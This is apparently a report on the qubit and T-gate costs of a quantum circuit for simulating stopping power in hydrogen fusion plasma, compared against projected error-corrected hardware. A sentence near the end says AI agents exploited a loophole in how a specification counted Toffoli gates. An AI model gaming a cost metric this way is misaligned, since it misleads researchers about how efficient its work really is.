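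Running time depends just as heavily on the hardware. In *Beyond NISQ*, the Caltech physicist John Preskill (2025) reports that Google's Willow processor takes about a microsecond for each round of error checks. An ordinary computer then has to work out from the checks which errors occurred, which took about 63 microseconds on average in Google's test, plus about 10 microseconds to receive the data. The delay matters because an error-corrected computer often needs the result of one measurement before it can choose the next operation. Machines built from movable atoms can use more efficient error-correcting codes, but moving the atoms slows each step.

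Long runs are also more likely to encounter rare faults. Willow had a burst of errors about once an hour, compared with once every ten seconds in Google's earlier hardware. Preskill found this encouraging but was not certain it would be enough for very long circuits.

### One stopping power at a time

The 500 runs give the stopping power at one density, one temperature and one particle speed. Fusion simulations need values over a wide range of all three. Shirobokov and colleagues do not estimate how many values a design study would require. A table covering ten densities, ten temperatures and ten speeds, for example, would take 1,000 full calculations, or 500,000 runs.

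A quantum computer might need to simulate only a limited number of the conditions in the table, especially those near the Bragg peak. Its results could then calibrate faster models, as detailed multi-atom simulations do today.

The circuit the agents proved correct already covers speeds up to about 4 atomic units. It can also handle other temperatures, as long as the momentum grid is still wide enough for the hotter electrons, because temperature affects only the preparation step.

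A different particle density, by contrast, would need a new specification, circuit and proof, because the specification fixes the size of the box and the number of particles in it. The type of hydrogen does not matter, since the simulation holds the nuclei still and their mass never enters the Hamiltonian. The same circuit would work for a deuterium–tritium mixture with the same number of nuclei in the box, although its mass density would be about 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre instead of 1.

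### How large a machine it would take

Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with two classes of future machine, each with limits on logical qubits and on T gates per run. Published estimates of these limits vary, so the paper gives a range for each. The table also includes the early error-corrected machines that Preskill describes.

| | Logical qubits | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|
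| Limit of an early error-corrected machine | about 100 | about 10⁶, of all kinds |
| Limit of a medium-term machine | 500 to 2,000 | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ T gates |
| Limit of an application-scale machine | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ T gates |
| Earlier fusion circuit, average run | 5,650 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates |
| New fusion circuit, average run | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ T gates |
| New circuit for the drug-metabolising enzyme | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ T gates |

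An average run of the earlier fusion circuit takes about three times as many T gates as the most capable application-scale machine could execute. Only its shortest runs, at 1 atomic unit of time, would fit on that machine, while every run of the new circuit would fit. A machine in the middle of the range, limited to 10¹¹ T gates, could use the new circuit to simulate up to 5 atomic units, which covers half of the 500 runs. The new circuit also needs fewer qubits than the smallest application-scale machine would have, but the earlier one needs more.

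The paper attaches no dates to these limits, and they are not a forecast of when a suitable machine will exist. The application-scale range is based largely on estimates of what large scientific problems need, and one of its sources is the 2024 stopping-power study. The comparison therefore shows that the fusion calculation, once unusually demanding, is now typical of such problems.

The term "application-scale" also varies in meaning. Preskill's (2025) talk slides use it for machines that can perform about 10¹² operations. Shirobokov and colleagues call a machine of that size medium-term and put application scale at 10¹⁵. They count operations by multiplying logical qubits by time steps, so a thousand qubits running for a billion steps perform 10¹² operations. If each T gate takes one step, an average run of the new fusion circuit takes 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations, several hundred times the capacity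 of the machines in Preskill's slides.

The same count also gives a rough limit on the error rate. The longest run of the new fusion circuit contains about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so a machine running it would need an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵, or preferably lower. A medium-term machine, as the paper defines it, would make about one error in 10¹² operations. The earlier circuit would have needed an error rate about 12 times lower than the new one does.

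The fusion circuit in its present form could not run on a medium-term machine. An average run would have to use at least 35 times fewer T gates, and storing the particles alone takes about twice as many qubits as the largest such machine would have. No redesign of the circuit could fix the qubit shortage unless the specification changed the particles or the way they are stored.

Rubin and colleagues mention simulating fewer particles as a way to make the calculation smaller. The computation would shrink roughly with the square of the number of particles. The result might then depend on the size of the simulated box, so it would no longer reliably represent bulk hydrogen, but it could still serve as a benchmark for other methods.

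### Hardware in late 2026

Preskill calls the first goal for error-corrected computing a "megaquop" machine, which could perform about a million quantum operations. It might run 100 logical qubits through 10,000 layers of gates. His rough guess was that tens of thousands of good physical qubits could be enough to build one.

Such a machine would be far too small for the fusion problem. A hundred qubits could hold the momenta of only five electrons. Even if the machine had enough qubits and all of its million operations were T gates, it would complete only about seven of the 747,000 walk steps in an average run.

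Preskill was speaking in December 2024, when one of the largest demonstrations had used 48 logical qubits on a device with 280 physical ones. The device could perform only a few rounds of error checks, and the researchers discarded any run in which they detected an error. That approach fails for long circuits because almost every run would contain an error. The calculation that Rojas reported in early December 2026 used 70 logical qubits, a modest increase from 48.

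QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, said in July 2026 that a million-operation machine needs an error rate of about one in a million, and that without error correction, noise overwhelms a computation after a few thousand operations. The company plans to offer such a machine, called Libra, through Amazon's cloud service in 2028, according to the blog next BIG future. Libra is supposed to have hundreds of logical qubits. Even if QuEra meets that target, an average run of the new fusion circuit would need more than four times as many logical qubits as Libra has and about 100,000 times as many operations as it can run.

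In his slides, Preskill gives no date for application-scale machines: "No one knows. It might take decades." He estimates that even 10¹² operations would require error rates about a billion times lower than those of 2025, and perhaps millions of physical qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues likewise conclude that their scientific simulations need far more resources than the first error-corrected computers will have. Running them on those computers would take further improvements of several orders of magnitude.

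### When spacetime cost misleads

Spacetime cost is least reliable for machines that execute many T gates at once or use different amounts of hardware for different logical qubits.

On a machine that runs T gates in parallel, the running time depends less on the total number of T gates than on the T depth, which is the number of successive layers of T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to minimise qubits multiplied by T depth for such machines. They don't report the T depth of either fusion circuit, so the reduction by that measure is unknown. It could be smaller than 11.8-fold, because the new circuit's subroutines share 213 workspace qubits, and two that need the same qubits cannot run at the same time.

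The value of the 23% reduction in qubits depends on the size of the machine. A machine with 3,900 logical qubits could not hold either circuit. One with 5,000 could hold the new circuit but not the old one, so the reduction would decide whether the calculation was possible. One with 10,000 could hold either, and the main benefit would be the ninefold reduction in T gates.

An error-correcting code that stores idle qubits compactly would shrink the space needed to store the particles more than the space needed for the ancillas, which carry out much of the computation. The new circuit has 390 ancillas instead of 1,702, so its advantage could then exceed 11.8-fold. The size of the effect is hard to predict because each walk step also operates on the particles' qubits, which are therefore not always idle.

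Any fixed counting rule also gives agents something to exploit. One loophole found during the search was in how a specification counted Toffoli gates.

Shirobokov and colleagues reply that both factors fell, so the new circuit is better however the two are weighted. This doesn't settle the comparison for machines whose speed depends on T depth or on which Clifford gates take significant time, because the paper counts neither T depth nor Clifford gates for the fusion circuits.
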